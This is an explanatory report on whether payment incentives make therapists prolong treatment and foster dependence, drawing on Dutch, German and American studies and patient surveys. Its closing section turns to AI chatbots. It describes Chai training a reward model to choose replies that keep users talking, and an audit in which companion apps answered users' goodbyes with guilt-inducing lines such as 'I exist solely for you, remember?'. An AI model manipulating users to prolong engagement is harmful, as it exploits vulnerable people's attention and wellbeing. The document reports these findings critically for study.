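Any therapist will sometimes finish just past a threshold by chance, but one who does it with patient after patient is probably doing it deliberately. Douven, Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier (2017), in *Do Altruistic Mental Health Care Providers Have Better Treatment Outcomes?*, used this difference to separate financially motivated therapists from altruistic ones. According to an earlier version, *Do Extrinsically Motivated Mental Health Care Providers Have Better Treatment Outcomes?* (2015), most therapists exploited the thresholds occasionally, while some ended every treatment at a threshold and others ignored them, so the bunching was not all due to a few greedy people.

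The altruistic therapists treated patients for less time and reported better results. They rated those results themselves, using the Global Assessment of Functioning, a score for how well the patient is coping. Better results could also have caused the shorter treatments, since therapists finish sooner with patients who recover quickly. Still, the finding suggests that the longer treatments did not produce better results, and that therapists under the same fee schedule respond to it very differently.

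### When a fifth of the patients disappeared

A therapist with a waiting list gains little by keeping a recovered client, so the temptation to prolong treatment should grow when patients become scarce. In 2012 and 2013, the Dutch government raised the amount patients had to pay themselves and stopped covering some milder diagnoses, and the number of treatments fell by about 20 percent. Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2021) compared treatment before and after the fall, adjusting for patients' diagnosis, severity and age.

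Self-employed therapists lost a corresponding share of their income, but they treated similar patients for only 2.1 percent longer. Their average payment per treatment rose by 1.1 percent, which could be due to chance. Even among the financially motivated therapists, it rose by only 2.5 percent.

The financially motivated therapists were already ending many treatments just past a threshold. To earn more from a patient who would have finished at 800 minutes, they now had to continue to 1,800, more than doubling the treatment. Few were willing to do that, but this doesn't mean they had stopped caring about money. If they had been paid per session, they would have earned more from even one extra visit, so the same fall in patient numbers might have had a larger effect.

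The salaried institutions responded more strongly, lengthening treatment by 8 percent without better results. Most of their staff had fixed hours and long-term contracts, so longer treatment did not raise their pay. Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet think the most likely explanation is that staff had been rationing their time. In 2010 adults waited about five weeks for a first appointment and another five for treatment to begin. When the pressure eased, therapists gave the remaining patients more time because they believed it would help.

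The institutions that lost the most patients did not lengthen treatment the most. They should have if institutions were extending treatment to make up for lost income, which they might want to do even if their staff had nothing to gain.

This evidence suggests overtreatment but doesn't prove it. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers had to assume that the earlier trend would have continued. The score is crude and may miss some benefits to patients. Part of the increase also came from appointments being closer together, since the number of days from start to finish rose by only 3.4 percent. Even so, therapists seem able to overtreat when they have only spare time and good intentions, which counts against the idea that removing the fee would prevent overtreatment.

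### American experiments with pay

American insurers have tried paying therapists a fixed sum for each patient, so that further visits take time but bring in no more money. Rosenthal (2000), in *Risk sharing and the supply of mental health services*, found that therapists paid this way provided 20 to 25 percent fewer outpatient visits than those still paid per visit. Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2014) describe the first group as salaried, but according to Rosenthal's abstract they received a fixed payment per case. Unlike a salaried therapist, a therapist paid per case can earn more by finishing early and taking on another patient.

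We therefore can't tell from Rosenthal's result how much of the gap was overtreatment by one group and how much was undertreatment by the other. A related study by Rosenthal, summarised on a US government page headed *Mental Health*, gives some reason to suspect undertreatment. Patients whose therapists received the fixed sum were more likely to get medication or a referral to a self-help programme or a community mental health centre, so the therapists seem to have passed some of the work to others. Visits would have fallen by only 10 percent, instead of 25, if the fixed sum had been $100 higher.

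Comparing salaries with fees comes closer to answering the question, and Jennison and Ellis did this in a single group practice in 1987. According to a summary by Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca, visits per therapist per month rose by 18 percent when the practice changed from salaries to fee-for-service. But therapists could have worked longer hours or seen more people, so the figure does not show that any patient stayed in treatment longer.

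The most rigorous American evidence comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned families in the Seattle area to different kinds of insurance. Some joined a prepaid group practice, which received a fixed sum for each member and so earned nothing from extra visits. Others had fee-for-service insurance. *Preliminary Results of a Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice* (Manning and Wells, 1986) compared the two groups when patients paid nothing for care. Members of both groups were equally likely to see a mental health specialist, but the fee-for-service group received an estimated 2.8 times as much care, measured by cost.

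Manning, Wells and Benjamin (1987) followed the families for five years in *Use of Outpatient Mental Health Services Over Time*, and the difference looked much the same. Members of the prepaid practice were about 50 percent more likely to see a specialist, while the fee-for-service group were more likely to receive care in more than one year. The prepaid practice thus treated more people but gave them less treatment. According to *The effects of a prepaid group practice on mental health outcomes*, the groups did not differ meaningfully in anxiety, depression or well-being, even among people who had been unwell at the start.

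Families were assigned to plans at random, so the difference in care can't be explained by sicker people choosing fee-for-service. But the plans differed in more than how they paid. A group practice can have its own habits and rules about how long treatment should last, and the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of money.

The Seattle patients also had no bill, whereas a private client who pays $150 a session has a strong reason to leave. In another randomised comparison, of 5,809 people with fee-for-service insurance, spending on psychotherapy was 133 percent higher when care was free than when patients paid 95 percent of the fee up to an annual limit, according to *How cost sharing affects use ambulatory mental health services* (1986). The 2.8-fold difference in Seattle therefore probably exaggerates the effect of a fee when the client pays it.

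### Higher fees and shorter hospital stays

More recent evidence on outpatient therapy suggests a much smaller effect. Alexandrov, Combemale and colleagues (2025), in *Medicaid Rates and Mental Health Services*, studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays providers a fee for each service. Between 2010 and 2019 the county made more than 800 changes to the fees of particular providers for particular services, most of them forms of individual, group or family therapy. The researchers compared services whose fees rose with services whose fees stayed the same or changed later.

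Payment rose by 20 percent on average, which led to 3.2 percent more services. Visits per client rose by just under 2 percent in the first quarter after the change, while the number of clients grew by a little over 1 percent over about a year. Providers first gave more visits to the people they were already seeing, as the incentive argument predicts, but the increase was small, at about one extra visit for every fifty.

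Nearly all of the response came from the largest fifth of providers, a group that included hospitals. Among most of the smaller ones, Alexandrov and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero. Therapists working alone, the critics' usual target, seem to have hardly responded. One reason may be that small practices were already full. Patients may also have needed the extra visits, since Medicaid usually pays less than other insurance and its patients have trouble finding care. The study did not measure whether patients got better.

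Hospitals face a similar choice about when to discharge a patient. Pott, Stargardt and colleagues (2020), in *Do discontinuities in marginal reimbursement affect inpatient psychiatric care in Germany?*, studied a payment system in which the daily rate for a psychiatric patient dropped by 16 to 32 percent after 10 to 22 days, depending on the diagnosis. In 2015 the authorities removed these drops. If hospitals had been discharging patients to avoid the lower rate, fewer patients should have left just before the old threshold after this change. In 12,627 cases at 82 hospitals, the researchers found no such decrease. Most beds were full and patients waited about a month for a planned admission, so the hospitals could have replaced a patient on the lower rate with one on the higher rate.

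Pott and colleagues suggest that doctors worry more about discharging a psychiatric patient too early, which may do serious harm, than about keeping one a few days too long, which seems safer. A conscientious clinician might therefore refuse to shorten treatment for money but agree to extend it. That would fit the Dutch bunching, and also two American studies in which long-term care hospitals received about $13,500 for keeping a patient past a threshold and discharged many patients soon afterwards. It would also mean that private therapists, whose fees reward longer treatment, might keep clients too long.

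The explanation does not fit all the evidence. Rosenthal's therapists cut visits when extra ones stopped bringing in more money, and a Swiss study that Pott and colleagues describe found that patients were discharged earlier after the way hospitals were paid changed. The German hospitals also had weaker incentives than one would expect from the rates alone. Insurers partly made up any shortfall in the hospitals' budgets during those years, many of the hospitals were not-for-profit, and about three quarters of the patients had severe conditions such as schizophrenia or depression. Outpatient therapists with healthier clients probably have more freedom to let money influence how long treatment lasts.

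### How long people stay

Treatment length does not directly measure dependency. A client may feel unable to cope without the therapist after six sessions, while another who needs forty may leave without difficulty. Only the first is dependent, but the second would look more concerning in a study of treatment length. The researchers who studied pay worked mainly from administrative records of visits, minutes and fees. They did not ask whether patients found it hard to stop, or what therapists said to those who wanted to stop. A therapist could also encourage dependency without adding sessions, for example by teaching a client to distrust their own judgment.

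The records are more useful for showing how many people stay in treatment long enough for the incentive to matter. In 2011 the average Dutch treatment took about 17 hours (995 minutes) with a self-employed therapist and 21 hours (1,251 minutes) at an institution, according to Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet. These totals include preparation and paperwork, and the patients had conditions serious enough for specialised care. The figures understate the longest treatments, because the system closed each record after a year and opened a new one. The American figures that Alpert cited also suggest that few people stay for long.

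Many clients leave before their therapist thinks they should. A 2015 meta-analysis by Fernandez and colleagues found that more than a quarter of people who start cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that usually has a planned end, drop out. Some probably leave because they are disappointed or can no longer afford to come. These clients risk getting too little treatment, and a therapist who persuaded them to stay might be helping them.

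Others may leave once they have improved as much as they want to, whatever the therapist had planned. Psychotherapy researchers call this point the *good-enough level*. If most clients behave like this, it limits what a therapist can gain by prolonging treatment, because clients will not keep paying for help they no longer want.

Patients who leave therapy sometimes return, though. *Patterns mental health utilization over time fee service population* followed about 14,000 Americans with fee-for-service coverage. Of those who used outpatient mental health services in 1980, almost 70 percent used them again in 1981 or 1982. Some may have been in continuous treatment and others may have relapsed, so the figure does not measure dependency. But it does mean that counting sessions in one year, or in one course of treatment, can miss a much longer relationship.

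The incentive to prolong treatment can have the most effect on people who stay for years. About a quarter of the people in Dutch mental health services receive long-term treatment in any year, according to *Decision making on (dis)continuation of long-term treatment in mental health services* (Koekkoek, van Meijel and colleagues, 2019). Services differ substantially in how long they treat people, and nobody has explained why. Koekkoek and colleagues found that therapists and patients negotiate the end of treatment instead of following an objective rule. A patient who depends on the therapist is in a poor position to negotiate, whether the therapist earns a fee or a salary.

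## What therapy patients report about dependence and abuse of power

For a long time, researchers had no good way to ask patients whether they felt able to leave therapy. Clinicians mostly thought of dependency as a trait that some patients bring with them. In *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) suspected that treatment itself could cause dependency, and developed the Care Dependency Questionnaire to measure it.

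### Eighteen statements about therapy

The researchers emailed 2,949 outpatients of Pro Persona, a large mental health institution in the east of the Netherlands. About 26 percent agreed to take part, and 742 remained after the researchers excluded minors and people still on the waiting list. These patients rated 36 statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). The researchers called the form "Therapy experience" to keep the word "dependency" from influencing the answers.

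They kept 18 of the statements, which measure three things. *Submissive dependency* is a need for the therapist's guidance and advice. *Need for contact* is a wish to stay in touch with the therapist and a dread of therapy ending. *Lack of perceived alternatives* is the belief that only this treatment or this therapist can help. The last three columns of the table show how closely each of these correlated with other answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

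| Part | Sample statement | Agreeing that "I am dependent on my treatment" | Severity of symptoms | Bond with the therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive dependency | "I need advice from my therapist when I have to make a decision" | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Need for contact | "I will miss the contact with my therapist once the treatment has finished" | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Lack of perceived alternatives | "Only my therapist can help me with my problems" | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

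Patients who saw no alternative were the most likely to call themselves dependent. Geurtzen and colleagues took this part of the questionnaire from research on couples, which found that people in a relationship tend to rate other possible partners less favorably. They suggest that patients may similarly come to have a lower opinion of the help they could get from friends and family. Their data provide only slight evidence for this, because patients who saw no alternative reported hardly less support from the people around them (a correlation of −0.12).

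The researchers dropped two sets of statements that sounded like dependency but turned out to measure something else. Patients who agreed that "My therapist really understands me" were describing a good relationship, and they were only slightly more likely to call themselves dependent. Patients who said they left all the initiative to the therapist tended to have symptoms of a dependent personality. Total scores on the remaining 18 statements correlated only weakly with dependent personality (0.28), so a patient's character explains little of their dependence on the therapist. Something about the treatment or the illness probably explains more, but the study could not identify what.

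The questionnaire does not quite measure dependency, meaning reliance beyond what helps. Someone can miss a therapist and still end therapy on time, and a patient with a severe disorder may be right that nothing else will work. Geurtzen and colleagues also set no score above which a patient counts as dependent. The average score was 4.18, just above the neutral midpoint of 4. Researchers can therefore use the questionnaire to compare patients or follow them over time, but not to determine what share of them are dependent.

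### Why the rates range so widely

Surveys of unwanted effects give widely differing estimates of how many therapy patients report depending on their therapist. For *Negative effects of psychotherapy* (2021), Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues started with 5,562 randomly chosen adults in Germany and in 2019 interviewed 244 who had been in therapy during the previous six years. Few reported dependency on the therapist, but those who did commonly attributed it to the treatment. This is the best sample for estimating how common dependency is among therapy patients in general, because the researchers did not recruit through clinics and about 65 percent of eligible people accepted the invitation.

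In *Frequencies and Predictors of Negative Effects in Routine Inpatient and Outpatient Psychotherapy*, Gerke, Meyrose and colleagues (2020) asked 197 former patients of a German outpatient centre about two signs of dependency. One person (0.5 percent) felt addicted to the therapist, and four (2 percent) had trouble making important decisions without the therapist. Among 118 people who had received therapy in hospital, the figures were 12.7 and 5.1 percent.

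The highest rate of dependence comes from a 12-week hospital programme for people with chronic depression. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* (Herzog, Häusler and colleagues, 2021) reports that 45.2 percent of patients felt dependent on their therapist. The researchers questioned 52 of the 65 patients who completed the programme, six to twelve months after discharge. The figure seems to be an average of the answers to two statements, one about feeling addicted to the therapist and one about finding decisions harder. 47 agreements out of 104 answers come to 45.2 percent, but no whole number of the 52 patients does, since 23 would be 44.2 percent and 24 would be 46.2. If the researchers calculated it this way, the share of patients who agreed with at least one statement was at least slightly higher, and possibly much higher.

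The setting probably explains much of the gap. Patients in this programme had two individual and two group sessions a week, as well as meetings with nurses and social workers. Nearly all had tried therapy before without recovering. The treatment, CBASP, focuses on the relationship with the therapist, who openly describes the feelings the patient's behaviour provokes. Many people with chronic depression were mistreated as children, and Herzog and colleagues suggest that some patients may have been experiencing a warm and predictable relationship for the first time. They add that 12 weeks may have been too short for patients to feel ready to manage alone.

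How researchers ask also matters. Strauss and colleagues used one questionnaire, while Gerke and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues used another. Even within Gerke's study, outpatients could only agree or disagree with statements about dependency, whereas hospital patients had four options. Someone who feels slightly dependent might choose "disagree" on the first form and the mildest agreement on the second. Herzog and colleagues counted mild agreement for other unwanted effects, so they seem to have counted it for dependency too.

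Gerke's outpatients were also looking back almost four years on average, compared with nine months for the hospital patients. Outpatients who had finished longer ago reported fewer side effects, perhaps because they had forgotten them or no longer thought them important. A patient who felt dependent during treatment and then managed well without it might reasonably answer no when asked about dependence four years later.

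Larger surveys have asked about harm in general. *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (Crawford and colleagues, 2016) surveyed patients of 184 services in England and Wales, and 763 of 14,587 (5.2 percent) reported lasting bad effects from treatment. According to The Psychologist, the 763 include people who agreed only slightly that they had experienced such effects. Strauss and colleagues put the response rate at 19 percent, so the true rate of lasting bad effects could be higher or lower. The question did not mention dependence, and patients may not regard their reliance on a therapist as a bad effect, so 5.2 percent is not an estimate of dependence, which could be more common.

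*Mostly harmless?* (Allison, Looi and colleagues, 2024) describes a later survey of National Health Service patients in which 14 percent reported lasting harm. Patients who felt they had not received the right number of sessions, or had not discussed their progress with the therapist, were more likely to report it. In a repeat of the German national survey described in Simply Psychology's *The Unspoken Risks of Psychotherapy*, 76 percent reported at least one negative effect, but only 2.5 percent said the effects were long-lasting. The most common complaint in the original survey was that unpleasant memories had come back, which can be part of effective treatment.

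Therapists often overlook the unwanted effects of therapy. The Psychologist describes interviews in which 74 percent of cognitive behavioural therapists at first said that a given client had experienced none. After going through a list with an interviewer, many recognised some, including dependency on the therapist's support. Clients who had been in therapy longer were more likely to have had at least one side effect. *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* quotes some clinicians who also considered long treatment a major risk for dependency, and who thought that therapists often fail to use treatment to make patients more self-reliant. But side effects have more time to appear in a longer treatment, and dependent clients may stay longer, so the link does not show that extra sessions make people dependent.

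### A side effect or a stage of treatment

High rates of dependence on a therapist are a concern if dependence hinders recovery, and Herzog and colleagues found signs that it does. When clinicians rated the depression, each extra point on the dependence score was associated with 64 percent lower odds that a patient had kept their improvement six months after discharge. In patients' own ratings, the link appeared at discharge but not six months later.

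The patients described their dependence only after they knew how treatment had turned out. Those whose depression had returned might have looked back on the programme less favourably, or found decisions hard because they were depressed. The sample was also small and had no comparison group. Most of the other negative effects were not clearly related to recovery.

*Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, by Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021), followed 100 patients through an eight-week day programme for depression in Lübeck, Germany. Patients rated their depression every week and completed the Care Dependency Questionnaire in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the study did not rely on their memory of treatment after it ended.

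In the main analysis, only a lack of perceived alternatives was linked to worse depression. Each extra point on its seven-point scale went with a depression score 0.44 points higher on a scale from 0 to 27, which is a small difference. When Glanert and colleagues added 75 patients from an earlier study of the same programme, all three parts of the questionnaire were linked to worse depression. An earlier Dutch study of students in clinical training found no link between dependence and outcome, but the students were much less dependent to begin with.

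These results do not show that dependence slows recovery. The analysis related dependence to depression over the same weeks, so worse depression could equally have caused the dependence. Patients who are not improving have good reason to feel that treatment is their only hope. Geurtzen and colleagues could not separate cause from effect either, because they questioned each patient only once.

Many clinicians regard some dependence as a normal and useful part of therapy. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who developed attachment theory, held that people need someone they can return to when they feel threatened, and that this security allows them to act independently. In a 2009 article that Geurtzen and colleagues quote, Berk and Parker wrote that "some degree of dependence is necessary" for therapy to work. They also warned that dependence can begin early, increase as treatment continues, and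 weaken patients' sense of control over their own lives.

The Dutch results fit the first half of that view. More dependent patients had better working relationships with their therapists, with correlations of about 0.3, although Geurtzen and colleagues had expected worse ones. Good working relationships predict better results in therapy. A patient who relies on the therapist may be more open to suggestions, which could help the patient recover but would also give the therapist more influence, whether helpful or harmful.

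In Lübeck, dependence fell during treatment instead of growing as Berk and Parker feared. The fall was moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations on the total score, and did not differ significantly between two very different treatments. One was CBASP, the close style of therapy used in Herzog's study. In the other, therapists kept more distance and worked on patients' habits of worrying. This is consistent with dependence being a stage that patients pass through, although an eight-week programme cannot show what happens to people who stay in therapy for years.

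Allison and colleagues suggest that adverse effects become more likely when a patient in intensive therapy depends too heavily on the therapist, comes to see themselves as a sick person and loses the ability to solve problems alone. By that standard, a high dependence score in the second week matters less than one that stays high after the patient has otherwise recovered. Therapy trials could measure this, but most do not record adverse effects systematically.

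### When therapists misuse their position

Patients need to be asked about abuse of power separately from dependence, because either can occur without the other. A patient may bring every decision to a therapist who never asked for this, and a therapist may bully a patient who feels no attachment. In the German surveys, patients were asked whether the therapist had hurt, ridiculed, coerced or assaulted them, or broken confidentiality.

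| What patients reported | Strauss and colleagues, national sample (244) | Gerke and colleagues, outpatients (197) | Gerke and colleagues, hospital patients (118) | Herzog and colleagues, hospital patients (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt or violated by what the therapist said | 16.8% | 3.6% | 20.3% | 19% |
| Forced to do something they did not want to do | 6.5% | 4.1% | 14.4% | 13% |
| Ridiculed | 5.7% | 1.0% | 3.4% | Not given |
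| Sexual abuse | 0.4% or 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Herzog and colleagues report an overall malpractice rate of 6.1 percent, which seems to be another average over several statements. Ten of their 52 patients agreed that the therapist's remarks had hurt them, eight of them only somewhat.

Much of what patients reported may not have been abuse. The statement about force gives exposure exercises and role play as examples, and both are standard treatments. A patient with a phobia who felt pushed to face what frightens them could truthfully agree with the statement. Remarks that hurt may also have been accurate and useful, and the critics who want therapists to challenge their clients would presumably accept some hurt feelings. But a patient who has learned to trust the therapist's judgment over their own may not recognise coercion.

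In Gerke's study, 28.8 percent of hospital patients reported some malpractice or unethical behaviour, compared with 7.1 percent of outpatients. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of diagnoses and previous therapy. They suggest that hospital life may contribute, since patients have little privacy and staff control their day. Hospital patients also cannot avoid a therapist they dislike as easily as outpatients, who can cancel their next appointment.

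The scoring could hide dependence in patients who were also mistreated. Gerke and colleagues reasoned that a side effect can occur only in properly conducted therapy, so anyone who reported malpractice received no side-effect score. A patient whose therapist had deliberately made them dependent and had also ridiculed them might count as a case of malpractice but not of dependency. The surveys also had no question about whether a therapist had discouraged the patient from leaving or from trusting other people, which would be closer to what critics mean by power-seeking.

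Sexual exploitation is too rare for small surveys to measure well. Strauss and colleagues report one case of sexual assault among 244 patients in their results but three cases of sexual boundary violations in their discussion, without explaining the difference. They note that an earlier German study found rates well above 5 percent.

A larger survey, *#patientstoo* (Clemens, Brähler and Fegert, 2021), covered every kind of health professional. Between February and April 2020, 2,503 people from a random sample of the German population took part, a response rate of 44.1 percent. They answered anonymously and sealed their forms in envelopes. Thirty-eight reported sexual contact, including groping as well as intercourse, with a health professional during treatment. Of the 36 who named the professional's occupation, 13 named a physician, eight a nurse and seven a psychotherapist.

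Seven people is a large number for such a small profession. Clemens and colleagues cite an estimate that 7 to 10 percent of Germans have ever had psychotherapy, which would be about 175 to 250 people in their sample. Seven cases would mean that roughly 3 to 4 percent of people who have ever been in therapy had sexual contact with a therapist. The true rate could easily be half or double that, because one or two more honest answers or misunderstandings would noticeably change the estimate. The estimate also covers a lifetime, while Strauss and colleagues asked about six years.

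More than half of those who were adults when the sexual contact happened told Clemens and colleagues that they had consented. But German law forbids sexual contact between health professionals and patients during treatment, and the researchers argue that patients cannot freely consent because the professional has so much more power. Most of the contact happened in outpatient care, where patients are more often alone with the professional. Therapy may increase the risk because it can involve a long and intimate relationship.

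In anonymous surveys cited by Clemens and colleagues, between 3.3 and 14.5 percent of physicians admitted sexual misconduct. These figures do not give a rate for psychotherapists, most of whom are not medical doctors. They also count offenders rather than victims. One physician may abuse many patients, and most of an offender's patients may never be abused.

Formal complaints show what patients object to most strongly, but not how often it happens. In an analysis of 1,482 German complaints about therapy, summarised by Simply Psychology, 22.8 percent involved sexual boundary violations, 30 percent involved social boundary violations, and 29.8 percent involved broken formal agreements, such as the length of sessions. Someone who complains has already recognised the behaviour as wrong and found somewhere to report it, so complaints probably miss many patients who are still under a therapist's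 influence.

### Dependence, abuse and the therapist's income

No study appears to have tested whether patients are more dependent, or suffer more abuse, when their therapist earns more by keeping them in treatment. None of these surveys compared patients of therapists who charge by the session with patients of therapists on a salary. The surveys also provide little evidence about people who pay for therapy themselves. Health insurers covered the cost for Gerke's outpatients, for example, and the English and Welsh survey took place in a public health service.

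Dependence occurs even where therapists have little to gain from it. Large Dutch institutions such as Pro Persona mostly employ salaried staff, yet their patients scored slightly above the midpoint of the questionnaire. The highest rate came from the German hospital programme, which was fixed in advance at 12 weeks, so therapists could not simply add sessions. A fee might still make dependence more common or harder to escape.

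In the German national survey, 24.2 percent of people who had finished therapy said the therapist had proposed the ending, and 39.2 percent had used all the sessions their insurer would pay for. So therapists do sometimes let patients go. The other therapists were not necessarily trying to keep their patients, because a patient may have suggested stopping before the therapist had reason to. Strauss and colleagues were worried about the endings that therapists proposed, since they did not know whether the patients had any say.

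Geurtzen and colleagues could not establish whether dependence rises with the length of treatment. Their patients had different conditions and were at different stages of treatment. A quarter had attended 15 sessions or fewer, and another quarter had attended more than 173. A better test would be to give the questionnaire to patients of salaried and fee-paid therapists at the start of treatment, at regular intervals during it, and several months after it ends.

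## How AI support products earn money and hold attention

Company records and product audits can directly test the incentive argument's third premise, that AI support tools have no financial gain behind them. Companies announce their prices and revenue, and anyone can download an app and see what happens when a user tries to leave.

### How ChatGPT makes money

OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers, developers who pay for each use of its models and, since February 2026, advertising. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ads for the free version and the $8-a-month Go subscription, but not for the more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch. By October, OpenAI had sold ads to more than 100,000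 advertisers.

Ad revenue of $1 billion a year comes to less than a dollar for each of OpenAI's more than a billion weekly users, whereas a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. The comparison is rough because subscribers on more expensive plans and people in many countries saw no ads at the time. Even so, OpenAI seems to gain much more from persuading a free user to subscribe than from showing that user ads. OpenAI says free users can also turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, so the company evidently treats each free message as a cost to recover.

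Anthropic and Google also sell subscriptions to Claude and Gemini, so they have the same reason to keep paying customers, regardless of their other revenue.

OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy, but many people use it that way. According to KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, OpenAI engineers told Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, that 5 to 10 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support. That would be 40 to 80 million people.

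In January OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. The more narrowly worded November policy excludes "significant mental health distress involving a specific person", and OpenAI adds that a passing reference to a sensitive matter does not necessarily keep ads out. This could be a looser rule or just a fuller description of the old one. Critics at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubt that such limits will last. Their *OpenAI's New Business Model* notes that Facebook kept allowing ads that damaged young people's mental health after it knew about the harm. That is a reason to keep checking OpenAI's ads, although the evidence concerns a different company.

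### Minutes and return visits

OpenAI has repeatedly denied trying to keep people in ChatGPT for longer. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. When the company announced ads five months later, it promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

OpenAI tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, and found that this measure mattered a lot to the company. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, for example, had made test users more likely to return daily.

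That October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that competition was fiercer than ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In December the chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and called for better speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday. Altman also paused work on advertising so that staff could concentrate on the chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*, but OpenAI announced the ads six weeks later.

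The promise about time and the goal for daily users are compatible, because a product can gain daily users without anyone staying longer. But return visits are also engagement, and they may matter more for dependency than time spent. Lipson's anxious emailer keeps coming back for reassurance but spends only a moment on each question, so a reminder about long sessions might never appear. OpenAI's count of daily users would not distinguish this person from someone who looks up a recipe every evening.

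Therapists who charge by the session also depend on return visits. Wright claims that chatbots keep users for as long as possible. That fits OpenAI's stated goals fairly well if it refers to months of use, and poorly if it refers to a single conversation. But the 5 percent goal covered users in general, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI aimed it at people in distress.

### How Chai trained for longer conversations

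Companion apps usually make money from a combination of subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. One of them, Chai, lets people talk to characters that other users have created. It had $20 million in revenue and more than a million daily users in March 2025, according to a press release from its maker, CHAI (2025).

Two years earlier, the company had published an unusually frank account of how it kept people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team took GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores possible replies, to predict whether a reply would keep the user in the conversation.

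The training examples came from the app's own logs, so nobody had to read and rate them:

label = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 if not

With K set to 1, a reply counted as good if the user answered it and bad if the conversation ended there. Setting K to 2 worked slightly better.

In the live app, GPT-J wrote four possible replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. Suppose a user writes that work was awful, and two of the possible replies are "Sorry to hear that, get some rest" and "What did your boss do this time?" People are more likely to answer the question, so the reward model would probably score it higher, even if rest was the better advice.

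Irvine and colleagues tested the system on Chai's customers by giving randomly chosen groups the chatbot with or without the reward model, a method known as an A/B test. With 12 million training examples, conversations became 51 percent longer. The highest figure in the paper's summary is 70 percent. They also followed new users for thirty days, using reward models that predicted different things:

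| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 people would have come back on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13.

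Avoiding replies that users would reject hardly lengthened conversations, but it increased return visits about twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. A company that wants customers to return may therefore lose little by promising not to maximise the time they spend. The result also gives some support to defenders of chatbots, because avoiding annoying users was part of the best way to keep them.

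Good ratings were a poor guide to what kept people talking. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to pick replies likely to earn the top rating of four stars, conversations got 1.2 percent longer, which could be due to chance. Response speed mattered more, since an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 percent.

The paper is rough in places, with a few results still given as "X%". More importantly, Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, and did not measure whether users felt better or had wanted to stop. The study is therefore clear evidence of design for engagement, but not of dependency.

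GPT-J is long obsolete, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to products in 2026. But the method needs only a chatbot and a large set of logs, and CHAI has kept developing it. Irvine and colleagues had planned to retrain the chatbot using the reward model. CHAI's *Applied Research* lists a technique that does this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, among those the company uses. The same page names "monetization and engagement" as measures that rise when the AI improves. Elsewhere CHAI credits training on user feedback with 68 percent more engagement than GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is also obsolete. The third premise is plainly false for this company.

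### When the user says goodbye

A conversation may be long because the user is enjoying it. The motive for prolonging it is easier to judge when the user has just said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies that moment.

In three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of the time, and more than half the time in some of the longest conversations. Most people just stop typing, so a company has no goodbye to answer with a clever farewell, but the heaviest users are the most likely to say one.

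The researchers then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to simulate the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.ai 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. The average across the five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies.

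To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion the researchers had built. After 15 minutes, each person said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
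|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | Not applicable | 0.23 | 16 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
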